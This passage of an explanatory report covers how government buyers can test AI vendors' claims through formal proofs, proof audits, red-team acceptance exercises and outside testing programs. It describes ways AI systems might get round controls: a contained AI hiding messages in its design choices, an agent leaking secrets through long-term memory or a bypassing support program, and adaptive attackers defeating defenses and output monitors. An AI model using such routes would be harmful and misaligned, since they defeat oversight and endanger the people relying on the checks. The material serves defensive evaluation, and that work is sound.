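For the armed drone, the world model would have to include navigation errors, the blast and people's movements. The specification could then refer to injured patients rather than coordinates on a list. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for world models runs from having no model, through simulators that learn from data and can't be inspected, to models that experts have fully audited and models derived from the laws of physics.

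Critics object that the world is too complicated to model and harm too vague to define. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss both problems. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may track harm well until a capable system searches for ways around it.

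In answer to the complaint about complexity, they say that a guarantee can include the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the chance of error per step, ε, is 1 in 1,000, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of success. To guarantee a 99% chance, ε must be about 1 in 100,000. The formula accounts for uncertainty, but someone has to estimate ε, and there is little data for doing so in situations that have never occurred.

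They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be so, but a model inside an AI is of little use to an auditor who cannot read it. They themselves doubt that any model of human behavior could be both accurate and understandable. Their solution is to list a range of things people might do and prove the system safe for each, but fewer useful actions will pass as that range widens.

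Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down. A tester can check a written assumption, but an engineer's unstated one may go unnoticed until it fails. The list can still leave something out, as the drone's list left out the new hospital.

They make a similar point about specifications, noting that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. Some useful specifications are simple, such as that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. A buyer is far more likely to receive a sound proof of something like these than of a chatbot's harmlessness.

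#### Where the idea stood in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to build such tools, the £59 million Safeguarded AI program. The program originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had canceled a phase of machine-learning research because it expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive soon anyway. The program moved £18 million from that phase into tools for modeling and proof.

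By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. According to the program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann has succeeded David Dalrymple, who launched the program, as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium. He said the program aims to put such an AI in a secure container and take out only products that come with proofs, not to prove that the AI itself is safe. He still thinks this approach is technically possible where people can reliably audit the specification.

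For the strictest safety, he would give the contained AI only problems with a single correct answer. An AI that could choose among many equally good designs for a mask might hide a message in its choice, so the specification needs enough criteria to leave only one design. He estimates that such tasks generate 5% to 12% of GDP. That is a lot of work, but it excludes most of what a vendor of a general-purpose assistant promises.

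The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised the usual doubt about world models, that he seemed to be "passing off my uncertainty from one place to another". Dalrymple answered that successful scientific theories have been fairly simple, so a large community of scientists could audit the assumptions even if nobody could follow the whole proof. He expected useful modeling tools at the end of 2027 and said there was nothing to try yet. He also put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, mainly because he thinks models are becoming wiser, not because proofs already provide protection. A vendor who sells an open-ended AI as provably safe today therefore claims far more than one of the idea's leading advocates does.

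### DARPA's search for guarantees

DARPA is seeking a different kind of guarantee through its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program, which is testing whether mathematics can predict how well a generative model will perform on tasks that nobody has tried it on. The program's 2024 call for research proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, stated that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist". Its web page, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, explains that evaluators now give models quizzes made for people, with no reason to think the answers would still be correct if the questions were reworded even slightly.

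One group of researchers develops the theory and another checks its predictions on real models. Kitware, a software company, has a $3.7 million contract for the checking, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The work begins with single problems and moves on to classes of problems. It also includes studying which model design suits a given class. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), which AIQ helped fund, came out in November.

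For single problems, predictions should fall within 5% of the measured result. A theory that predicted a score of 90% could succeed if the model scored 86%, so a successful prediction could not confirm a near-zero error rate. Under the call, AIQ was to have two 18-month phases starting in January 2025, so it should end around the start of 2028. Until then, a company's place in the program shows that it has a research contract, not that its product carries a guarantee.

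### A seven-step proof audit

A buyer can audit a proof without being able to write one. The buyer's office will need a specialist for some steps, but its own staff should do the fifth and seventh.

1. **Obtain the theorem in plain words.** The vendor should write one paragraph that says what the system cannot do and under what conditions. A vendor who cannot do this has no theorem to audit, and the office should test the claim like any other.
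2. **Obtain the proof files.** These include the model, the specification, every definition, the derivation and the versions of the tools. A certificate or a summary is not enough.
3. **Rerun the checker.** The office should do this on its own machine, preferably with a second checker that different people wrote. Lean itself has had a bug that undermined its checking, as Xena notes, and two separate programs are less likely to share a mistake.
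4. **List the axioms.** An axiom is a statement that the proof accepts without deriving it. Lean prints the list on command. A few standard mathematical axioms are normal, but anything about the product needs an explanation.
5. **Have mission experts review the specification.** They could write 20 short scenarios, mark each as acceptable or not, and ask the vendor how the specification classifies them. Every disagreement is an error in one or the other. AI can help by suggesting cases where two versions of a specification would give different results.
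6. **Confirm that the delivered code is what the vendor proved.** A proof about source code usually relies on the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the machine. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about the finished instructions themselves, which removes that dependence. For neural networks, the office should also ask about rounding, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers do not use it.
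7. **Test the assumptions in the field.** Each assumption about people, sensors, networks or data needs its own trial under realistic conditions.

### An agent that "cannot leak"

Suppose a vendor offers an intelligence agency an AI agent that reads internal files and sends unclassified summaries to an ally's network. The vendor claims in its brochure that the agent is "mathematically proven never to leak classified information".

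When asked to state the theorem in plain words, the vendor explains that a gateway between the agent and the ally blocks every message from any session in which the agent has opened a file with a classified label. This claim is much narrower than the brochure's but much more believable, because the gateway is a small, ordinary program and the theorem holds no matter how the agent behaves.

The vendor hands over the files, and two checkers accept the proof. But the list of axioms includes a statement that the gateway always reads labels correctly, which the vendor had assumed instead of proving. The vendor's engineers supply the missing proof within a week, with an AI's help.

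The agency's security officers then write their scenarios. In one, the agent opens a secret file on Monday and saves a note in its long-term memory. On Tuesday it starts a new session, consults the note and sends a message. The specification allows this because the agent has opened no classified file that day. The vendor changes the specification so that a note carries the highest label of anything the agent had read before writing it, and repairs the proof.

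Technicians build the gateway from the verified source code and find that its fingerprint matches that of the delivered copy. But the delivered package also contains a remote-support program with its own network connection, which bypasses the gateway. The formal model had left out this program, and the vendor removes it from the package.

The remaining assumption is that the files are labeled correctly. Staff read a random sample of 1,000 files labeled unclassified and find classified material in 12. If the agent opens 20 such files in a session and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one contains classified material is 1 − 0.988^20, or about 21%. The theorem allows the gateway to let the resulting summary through.

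The brochure's claim is therefore false, but that alone may not justify rejecting the product. The audit has produced a gateway that reliably enforces labels, and the agency can reduce the remaining risk by correcting its labels or having a person review outgoing summaries. Because the theorem doesn't mention the AI model, the vendor can replace the model without a new proof, provided the gateway stays the same and remains the only way out.

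## Red-team testing as a condition of acceptance

The gateway in that example stops classified files from leaving the agency, but an enemy might still trick the agent into sending the ally a false report that contains no secrets. To find out how hard that would be, the agency needs a red team, meaning people or programs that attack the system on its behalf. *AI Red Teaming*, guidance from CISA, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency, defines AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation, so an attack by the vendor's staff does not qualify.

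Most red-team exercises are meant to find flaws so that someone can fix them. The testers try whatever they like, the vendor may help, and a long list of findings counts as a success. That freedom is unfair when the result decides whether the vendor gets paid. No vendor can sensibly promise that its system will withstand any attack by anyone for any length of time, and a buyer who wants to back out could always find some flaw. An office that is keen to buy could also stop the attack after a few hours without findings. Before an acceptance exercise begins, the buyer and vendor therefore need to agree on the adversary, the time and skill available to the testers, limits on what they may do, a severity scale and a pass rule.

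The Pentagon's ordinary cybersecurity testing already separates the two purposes. Testers first work with the developers to find weaknesses and later play the enemy. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for companies interested in a DARPA program, Bastian (2025) said that the department had no equivalent phases for AI, no testing ground for AI red teams, and no proper guidelines for certifying them.

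Department of Defense guidance recommends attacking AI systems to test them but lets the buyer decide what counts as passing. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial and continuous testing among its methods. Tradewinds' *Responsible AI Toolkit*, which the department provides for its AI projects, tells each project to define its own thresholds because the project's staff know the field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues instead for standard safety thresholds during procurement. A common threshold would make products easier to compare, but a chatbot that answers questions about leave and a tool that recommends targets face very different adversaries. It would make more sense to standardize the severity scale and the report format, and let each office set its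 own thresholds.

### The crowdsourced pilots

The CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, has tried recruiting large groups of testers. Its first contest, scheduled for 29 January to 27 February 2024, offered $24,000 to people who could show that an open-source chatbot was biased for or against legally protected groups in plausible military uses. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), the companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran the contest and scored entries against a rubric.

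In *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, the contest's winner, a security researcher who blogs as securingdev, praised the organizers for trying something new but described constant disputes over scoring. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for the prize round, and securingdev alone submitted 150 findings during the contest. The judges had no agreed categories for scoring them. They dismissed some because the chatbot had hedged with words like "might" or "likely", and threw out roughly a dozen others after securingdev asked them to correct the priority. ConductorAI also changed some rules before the prize round. This is one contestant's account, but it is plausible for a first attempt. In an acceptance test, the vendor could dispute every finding, and those disputes could decide a contract worth millions.

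A larger pilot followed in the fall of 2024. According to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models for two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) reports that the participants used fictional patients and that the organizers masked the models' names to prevent bias.

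That is about four findings per person. The total does not show how many conversations it took to find them, how serious they were or which model had the most, so a buyer cannot use it to judge whether any of the three models is fit for a clinic. But the pilot was meant to find problems, and it seems to have done that well. The CDAO planned a playbook for other offices that want to run similar exercises. It also planned to turn the results into datasets for evaluating future vendors, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025).

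### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Such datasets are useful because every vendor faces the same questions and an office can rerun them cheaply after each update. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, notes that testers can check a system against threats that red teams have already uncovered. But a fixed test contains only what earlier attackers thought of, usually against a different product, and it can't change its approach after a failed attempt as a real attacker would.

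*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that attackers who adapted to each defense's design got past a broad set of recent defenses more than 90% of the time. The same defenses had reported failure rates near zero on fixed tests. A vendor's near-zero failure rate on a fixed test is therefore very weak evidence that the product would withstand a determined enemy.

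The 90% figure may overstate the danger to a particular buyer, because researchers often give their attackers more access than an enemy would have. According to DARPA's SABER announcement (2025), which concerns battlefield AI, most published attacks assume full knowledge of the model and complete control of its inputs, so DARPA treats their success rates as an upper bound. *ACEA* (2026), which describes a platform for matching attackers against defenders, observes that practitioners need to know how a particular attacker fares against a particular defender, but that current practice makes this surprisingly hard to find out.

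*IH-Challenge* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. Its researchers paid 127 remote workers to attack three versions of a small OpenAI model and to refine their attempts as they went. The second version had extra training on which instructions to obey when they conflict, and the third added a monitor that checks the model's output. The bounty was $510 for most combinations of version and task type. The last column of the table is the total number of attempts divided by the number of tasks on which an attacker succeeded.

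| Version | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Attempts per broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36% | about 90 |
| With extra training | 265 | 52 | 12% | about 450 |
| With extra training and monitor | 268 | 43 | 7% | about 610 |

The training cut the share of broken tasks to a third. Attackers also tried harder, so their effort per success rose fivefold. The monitor's benefit is less certain, because attackers broke about 31 tasks without it and 19 with it, and that difference could be due to chance. The tasks also came from the collection the researchers had built for training, so the model might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

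### An acceptance exercise from start to finish

Suppose the intelligence agency makes its final payment for the agent depend on a red-team exercise. It first writes a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what access they have. The adversary is a foreign intelligence service that wants the ally to act on false information. The service can publish material that the agent will read, but it has no password and no spy inside the agency.

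Red-team testing is less useful when its target is vague. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a researcher describes six red-team exercises by technology companies. Many had targets as broad as "risks to national security", which can encourage testers to concentrate on whatever is easiest to explore.

Four testers work for four weeks, a total of 640 hours. At least two must have broken AI agents before, and one must know how the agency writes its reports. The testers receive the vendor's design documents because they have only a month to learn what a foreign intelligence service, which would not be given the documents, could spend years learning. They work on a copy of the system with invented files and a dummy inbox in place of the ally's. They may not attack real staff or the vendor's other customers.

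The agency and the vendor then agree on a severity scale.

| Severity | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The ally receives a false warning of an attack | The product fails |
| Serious | A summary gives the wrong place or date for an event | The product fails if testers find it within 200 hours |
| Moderate | The agent stops working until staff restart it | The vendor must fix it within 30 days |
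| Minor | A summary is oddly worded | The testers record it |

A referee who works for neither side decides how severe each finding is. A finding counts only if the referee can reproduce it at least once in 20 attempts. Before the exercise, the referee asks both sides to classify 20 invented failures, which reveals disagreements before anyone knows which side they will favor.

The pass rule also requires the agent to stay useful. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing of AI gives the example of a chemical-weapons detector whose developers earn rewards only for catching attacks. The detector may raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. Similarly, an agent that refuses to summarize anything is almost impossible to mislead but useless. The agency therefore requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of 200 ordinary requests.

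Defense Digital Service's *The Hack the Pentagon Bug Bounty Playbook* (2022) describes a typical schedule of four weeks to prepare, four to attack and four to wrap up, and the agency follows that schedule. After 70 hours of attacks, a tester gets the agent to report a wrong date, and the referee repeats the result in 6 of 20 tries. The product has failed, but the testers continue because the vendor needs to know what else is wrong. After 310 hours, a false warning reaches the dummy inbox.

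The report gives the hours, skills and access each finding took, how often the referee could repeat it, and how severe it was. It also lists what the testers tried without success and what they had no time to try. The vendor gets a general description of each weakness and a few examples, but the agency withholds 40 variations on them.

The vendor has four weeks to make repairs and one retest. Two of the four testers are new. The repaired agent resists all the reported attacks and 38 of the 40 variations, and the other two cause only moderate failures. The testers then spend another 640 hours looking for new weaknesses. They find the first serious failure after 430 hours, and they find no critical failures. The share of acceptable ordinary answers has fallen from 95% to 92%, which is still above the pass mark. The agency accepts the agent on condition that a person approves any warning before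 it goes to the ally.

### What "no breach found" supports

The agent withstood one particular team for 640 hours in the retest without a critical failure, but this does not prove that it is safe, or even that the foreign service in the threat model would fail. If testers find critical failures at a constant average rate, then by the rule of three that rate could still be as high as one every 213 hours. A foreign service with ten people working for a year would put in about 20,000 hours, enough to find more than 90 failures at that rate, though it might also find none. The same caution applies to the HACMS helicopter, because its red team had skill and time but not an enemy's budget.

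For this reason, the most useful result to report is the effort needed to cause the first serious failure. In the example, this rose from 70 hours before the repairs to 430 after them. An official can compare those figures with the effort a likely enemy could make, which a bare "pass" would not allow. The report should also give the money and computing power used, since the UK AI Security Institute's network tests show that AI models can now do some of this work.

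One team's figure is not very reliable, however. Even if the repairs had achieved nothing, the second figure would be at least six times the first about one time in seven, assuming a constant rate of discovery. Several teams working separately give a better estimate. Suppose one team finds a serious failure after 90 hours, another after 210, and a third finds none in 300. That is two failures in 600 hours, or an average of 300 hours per failure. With so few failures, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 2,500 hours. The third team's result should be reported as "more than 300 hours", because leaving it out would make the product look weaker than it is.

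### SABER

DARPA's SABER program, which aims to create an exemplary AI red team for the battlefield, includes time and cost in its scoring. The program's web page, *SABER*, says that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated the theoretical attacks in operational settings. The program lasts 24 months, and proposals were due in May 2025, so it is probably still under way.

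The plan has two nine-month exercises, the first against self-driving ground vehicles and the second against drones. Each has four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline for the other three. The team tries to slow the vehicles down and to make the drones fail their missions. It gets no passwords or model files in advance and must attack through the AI, so taking direct control of a vehicle's steering is not allowed.

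DARPA scores the red team with the formula

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The θs are weights that add up to 1. The score should rise 10% above the baseline by month three, 20% by month six and 40% by month nine.

Suppose P has a weight of one half, and time and cost a quarter each. In the first experiment, the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed, and the attack takes 0.6 of the maximum time and 0.4 of the maximum cost. The score is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54. The team could reach the 40% target by cutting its time and cost by about three-quarters, even if the vehicle still kept 80% of its speed. That would be progress for a red team, since a cheap attack is a bigger threat than an expensive one, but a buyer deciding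 whether to accept the vehicle would need to see the three numbers separately. The inverse of the score falls as attacks become more effective, so it is better read as a measure of resistance than, as Bastian describes it, a proxy for operational security risk.

SABER covers systems that classify and interpret data, not generative ones. It won't directly help the buyer of a chatbot, but its approach should still carry over. Bastian, who manages the program, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the model and needed to consider the sensors, data and communications around it. The program's partners include the test director's office, so its methods may be used in operational tests.

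### Objections and replies

The result of a red-team test depends on who attacks, and vendors can object to it on those grounds. No contract can remove this problem entirely, but the buyer can reduce it by specifying the testers' experience and using more than one team. The buyer can also measure a team's skill by having the team attack a system with known weaknesses. If the team finds only two of ten, its failure to break the new product is weak evidence that the product is secure.

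Vendors may also block the reported attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. The 40 secret variations and the retest's new testers guard against this.

Secrecy limits who may take part. SABER's lead contractors each needed at least three senior managers who were US citizens with secret clearances, and many of the best attackers would not qualify. A buyer can split the work into two stages. Outsiders first attack an unclassified copy with invented files, much as the clinicians used fictional patients, and a small cleared team then attacks the real configuration. The outsiders will miss weaknesses that appear only with real data. But secrecy does not justify skipping the test, because Manual 5000.101 also covers AI systems in special access programs, which are among the department's most closely guarded.

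The hardest objection to answer is that a pass rule allowing no serious failures could reject every available product if adaptive attackers beat most defenses. But the agency's current method has weaknesses too, since foreign services have long fooled human analysts with planted stories. The same red team could, with managers' consent, spend the same number of hours trying to deceive the analysts who now write the summaries. If the team succeeds after 50 hours with the analysts and 430 with the agent, rejecting the agent would leave the ally more exposed.

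Any comparison between the agent and a human analyst has to allow for scale, because a trick that fools the agent may work on every copy of it the same day, while an analyst who falls for a planted story makes one mistake. The agency might therefore want the agent to be several times harder to fool than a person, or it might restrict what the agent can do.

The buyer can also restrict how an agent is used instead of simply passing or failing it. An agent that withstands red-team attacks for 70 hours might be allowed to draft summaries for analysts who check the sources, and one that lasts 400 hours might be allowed to write to the ally with a person's approval. Setting these levels in advance lets the agency use an imperfect product without treating it as if it had passed a harder test. The agency should repeat the exercise after each major update, and at least once a year even if the product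 hasn't changed, because attackers will have better tools by then.

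## Programmes in which outsiders tested claims for the government

Few offices could assemble expert attackers, a referee and hundreds of graded tasks for every product that a vendor calls revolutionary. In four American programs, people outside the buying office tested face recognition software, methods of forecasting world events, designs for quantum computers, and psychics' supposed ability to describe places they had never visited.

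### Face recognition

Face recognition vendors give NIST a working program, and NIST runs it on its own collections of photographs. In its 2018 identification tests, according to NIST, developers could not use most of these photographs for training or practice. One collection came from the internet, so developers might have had some of the pictures, but they did not know which ones NIST had picked.

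In identification, face recognition software searches a gallery of known people for the person in a new photograph. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) gives two error rates. A false negative is a search that misses someone who is in the gallery, and a false positive is a search that returns a match for someone who isn't. The operator sets how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Raising this threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a vendor can make either rate look good by letting the other get worse.

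Suppose 20,000 travelers who are on no watchlist pass through an airport each day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, guards would stop 20 of them daily, and the airport would have to decide how many suspects it was willing to miss to reduce that number. NIST tests for this use and also for that of an investigator with one photograph and plenty of time, who might prefer to look through a list of the most likely candidates with no threshold.

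Participation in NIST's facial recognition tests is wide. Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing* reports that the 2019 results covered 203 algorithms from 51 companies and a university. NIST described the developers as a substantial majority of the industry. A buyer can reasonably ask any vendor that did not take part why it didn't. The tests now run continuously. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes the March 2026 results for verification (checking whether two photographs show the same person). Iris ID and the Vietnamese company FPT Telecom entered for the first time, and half a dozen earlier participants submitted new software.

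In its main tests, NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four months, so developers can't easily try many versions and advertise only the best score.

In December 2019 NIST published a study of how the performance of face recognition algorithms differed between demographic groups. It tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. The results contradict any vendor who says that a single accuracy figure holds for everyone, though NIST was not checking any one company's claim. A border agency therefore needs the error rates for the people who cross its border.

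A good score does not show how the software will perform with the buyer's cameras and lighting, or how well guards will handle its alerts. NIST says that naming a product in its report does not imply that NIST recommends it or that it is the best available for the purpose. Vendors still use the results in their marketing. In August 2026, for example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the identification test and presented it as confirmation of the company's leadership.

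### The forecasting tournament

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to compare methods of predicting world events. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* explains that the agency wanted better ways to collect, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts. According to ExecutiveGov, five teams took part and drew on thousands of forecasters around the world.

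All the teams answered the same questions, and what they handed over was simply a set of probabilities. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes more than 200 questions chosen by the intelligence community, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

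(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

This formula rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the true probability is p, the score to expect from a forecast of f is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when f equals p. The score heavily penalises exaggerated confidence, so a forecast of 99% for something that does not happen scores 0.98. IARPA scored the forecasts over time, so a team also gained by moving toward the right answer early.

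The Good Judgment Project, a university team, won a forecasting tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the team beat a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. These percentages are reductions in the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, so a 60% margin could mean a score of 0.10 against 0.25. The figures come from Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the winning team, but an outside agency set the questions and the scoring rule.

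The team's best method was also on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. This figure is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If four-fifths of the questions were about unusual events that never happened, someone who answered "probably not" every time would have been right 80% of the time. The control group faced the same questions, so the method's margin over that group is much better evidence.

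Tetlock also said that the project outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25% or 30%. In that market, analysts with classified information bet on events, and the prices served as forecasts. Tetlock added that his superforecasters, the most accurate people the project had found, beat the project's own unclassified market by about the same margin. The two markets were therefore about equally accurate. This suggests that secret information added little on these questions and that choosing good forecasters added a lot, although the result is often described as a victory of amateurs over spies.

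The tournament covered only questions with clear answers that arrived within its time limits. It could not show whether the same people would do well on vaguer or longer-range questions, or whether officials would make better decisions with better forecasts.

### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is the closest match to an extraordinary AI claim, because its reviewers must judge a machine that nobody has built. A quantum computer uses the behavior of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations that are impractical on an ordinary computer, such as simulating some materials or breaking some codes. Today's machines make too many errors for most of this. DARPA wants to know whether any company can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose calculations are worth more than the machine costs. In its slides, DARPA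 (2025) put the milestone for scientific usefulness at more than $10 million and the one for industrial usefulness at more than $1 billion.

The initiative grew out of a smaller pilot in 2024 and has three stages. The table gives the companies that DARPA listed on 8 October 2026.

| Stage | The company's task | Maximum award | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a complete machine and a plausible way to build it soon | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
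| B | Write a research plan that sets out the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Work with a government team that checks whether the design is buildable and would operate as intended | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

Entrants to Stage A submitted written abstracts and then spent a day presenting their ideas to a team of American quantum experts (DARPA, 2025). *DARPA's quantum benchmarking push* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that 16 companies went through the first six-month round. Eleven moved on to Stage B in November 2025. Microsoft and PsiQuantum instead came through the pilot, whose last phase had the same technical goals as Stage C (DARPA, *Stage B Selection*). Four more companies have since joined them in Stage C.

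The review becomes more demanding as the funding increases. In Stage C, a full-size team is to examine "the components, subsystems, and algorithms" while the company is still working on them. Joe Altepeter, the program's manager, promised in Data Center Dynamics' *DARPA announces 15 companies selected for first phase* that the review would not slow the companies down. The six companies now in Stage C could receive up to $1.8 billion in total, but DARPA can stop at the end of a stage if a design looks hopeless. The FBI's contract for the Virtual Case File had no such decision points.

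DARPA judges each design on its merits and does not rank the companies or plan to choose a winner, so all of them or none could succeed. It has also made late entry fairly easy. Google joined Stage A in September 2025, and in March 2026 DARPA reopened the stage to organizations it had not yet funded, according to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026). DARPA removes companies from its list between contracts, so a company missing from the list has not necessarily failed.

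DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, partly because the obstacles differ from one technology to another. This is weak support for any single company, because the forecast could be right even if each company's own claim is probably false. If each of the six companies in Stage C had an independent 11% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%.

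Until somebody builds the machine, the reviewers can establish only that they have found no fatal problem in the plan. They also have to estimate what the machine's calculations will be worth in 2033, which depends on how good ordinary computers are by then. A company that reaches Stage C can truthfully tell investors that government experts are taking its design seriously, but not that they have confirmed it works.

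### The remote-viewing review

In remote viewing, a person tries to describe a distant place or a hidden picture with no ordinary means of knowing about it. The CIA ran a remote viewing program from 1972 to 1977, and the Defense Intelligence Agency later ran its own, eventually called Star Gate. SRI International did the early research, and SAIC took over in the 1990s.

Edwin May, who directed SRI's remote viewing research, and his colleagues analyzed 25,449 trials in *Review of the Psychoenergetic Research Conducted at SRI International (1973-1988)*. They put the odds against getting such results by chance at better than 2 × 10²⁰ to 1 and concluded that remote viewing "can provide useful information".

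In 1995 Congress wanted the CIA to consider taking the program back. The agency first hired the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit research organization, to evaluate it. Mumford, Rose and Goslin delivered *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (1995) within four months. They recruited two expert reviewers with opposite leanings. Jessica Utts, a statistician, had published favorable work on the paranormal and was one of May's co-authors on the SRI analysis. Ray Hyman, a psychologist and prominent skeptic, had served on a National Research Council committee whose 1988 report found little or no support for remote viewing. Two scientists with no background in the subject joined them to weigh any disagreements the experts could not resolve.

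The program handed over its reports, about 80 publications. May also told the panel which studies he considered strongest, so he could not later object that the reviewers had picked weak ones.

#### The statistical dispute

In the better experiments, a viewer described a hidden photograph. A judge who did not know the answer then ranked five photographs by how well they matched the description. By luck alone, the right photograph would have an average rank of 3. Utts (1995), in *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, measured success as

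effect size = (3 − average rank) / √2

which has a maximum of about 1.4. Across roughly 450 of SAIC's remote-viewing sessions the effect size was 0.23, equivalent to an average rank of about 2.7. That is a small improvement on guessing, but over so many sessions luck would produce it less than once in a million times.

Utts concluded that psychic functioning was "well established" and that looking for more proof would waste money. She cited results from four other laboratories that used a similar method, where people picked the right target out of four between 32% and 37% of the time, rather than the 25% expected by chance. She thought it unlikely that different flaws in different laboratories would produce such similar results.

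Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, agreed that luck could not explain the numbers and admitted he could not name a flaw that would, but he still rejected her conclusion. The experiments used many of the same viewers and photographs, and May himself was the only judge. Secrecy had kept other laboratories from repeating the work. Earlier telepathy experiments had also looked flawless to the experts of their day, until a participant confessed to cheating. The results also conflicted, because another laboratory had succeeded only with video clips, while SAIC's first experiment succeeded only with still photographs.

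Utts replied that scientists often establish an effect before they can explain it. The study that linked aspirin to fewer heart attacks included 22,000 men and would not have reached statistical significance with a tenth as many. This reply is a good answer to the demand for a theory but a weaker one to the worry about a hidden flaw, because more trials with the same judge would repeat any such flaw.

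The odds of 2 × 10²⁰ to 1 apply only to luck as an explanation, so even a small chance of a hidden flaw matters far more, as it does with leaked test tasks. Utts and Hyman largely accepted the same statistics but disagreed about how likely such a flaw was. Mumford and colleagues concluded that the statistical anomaly was real but that the experiments had not shown its cause to be paranormal. Both Utts and Hyman wanted new judges to rescore the sessions, which would have been an easy way to test one obvious suspicion, but the review did not do this.

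#### The finding on intelligence value

Mumford and colleagues examined the program's usefulness separately, and the evidence on that question was much clearer. They interviewed seven representatives of the agencies that had requested viewings, three viewers and the program's manager. They also had the agencies' ratings of 40 viewings from 1994 and 1995. The ratings averaged 3.0 for accuracy, on a six-point scale where 1 was best, and 3.5 for value, on a scale where 1 meant major significance and 5 meant no value.

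Nobody had used a viewing to guide an intelligence operation. The reports were vague, contradicted one another and contained much that was false or irrelevant. May estimated that about 20% of what a viewer said was accurate, but an analyst could not tell which 20%. The two agencies that gave the best ratings had also told the viewers more about their targets. Viewers admitted that they sometimes changed a report to fit known facts, and said that earlier managers had done so too.

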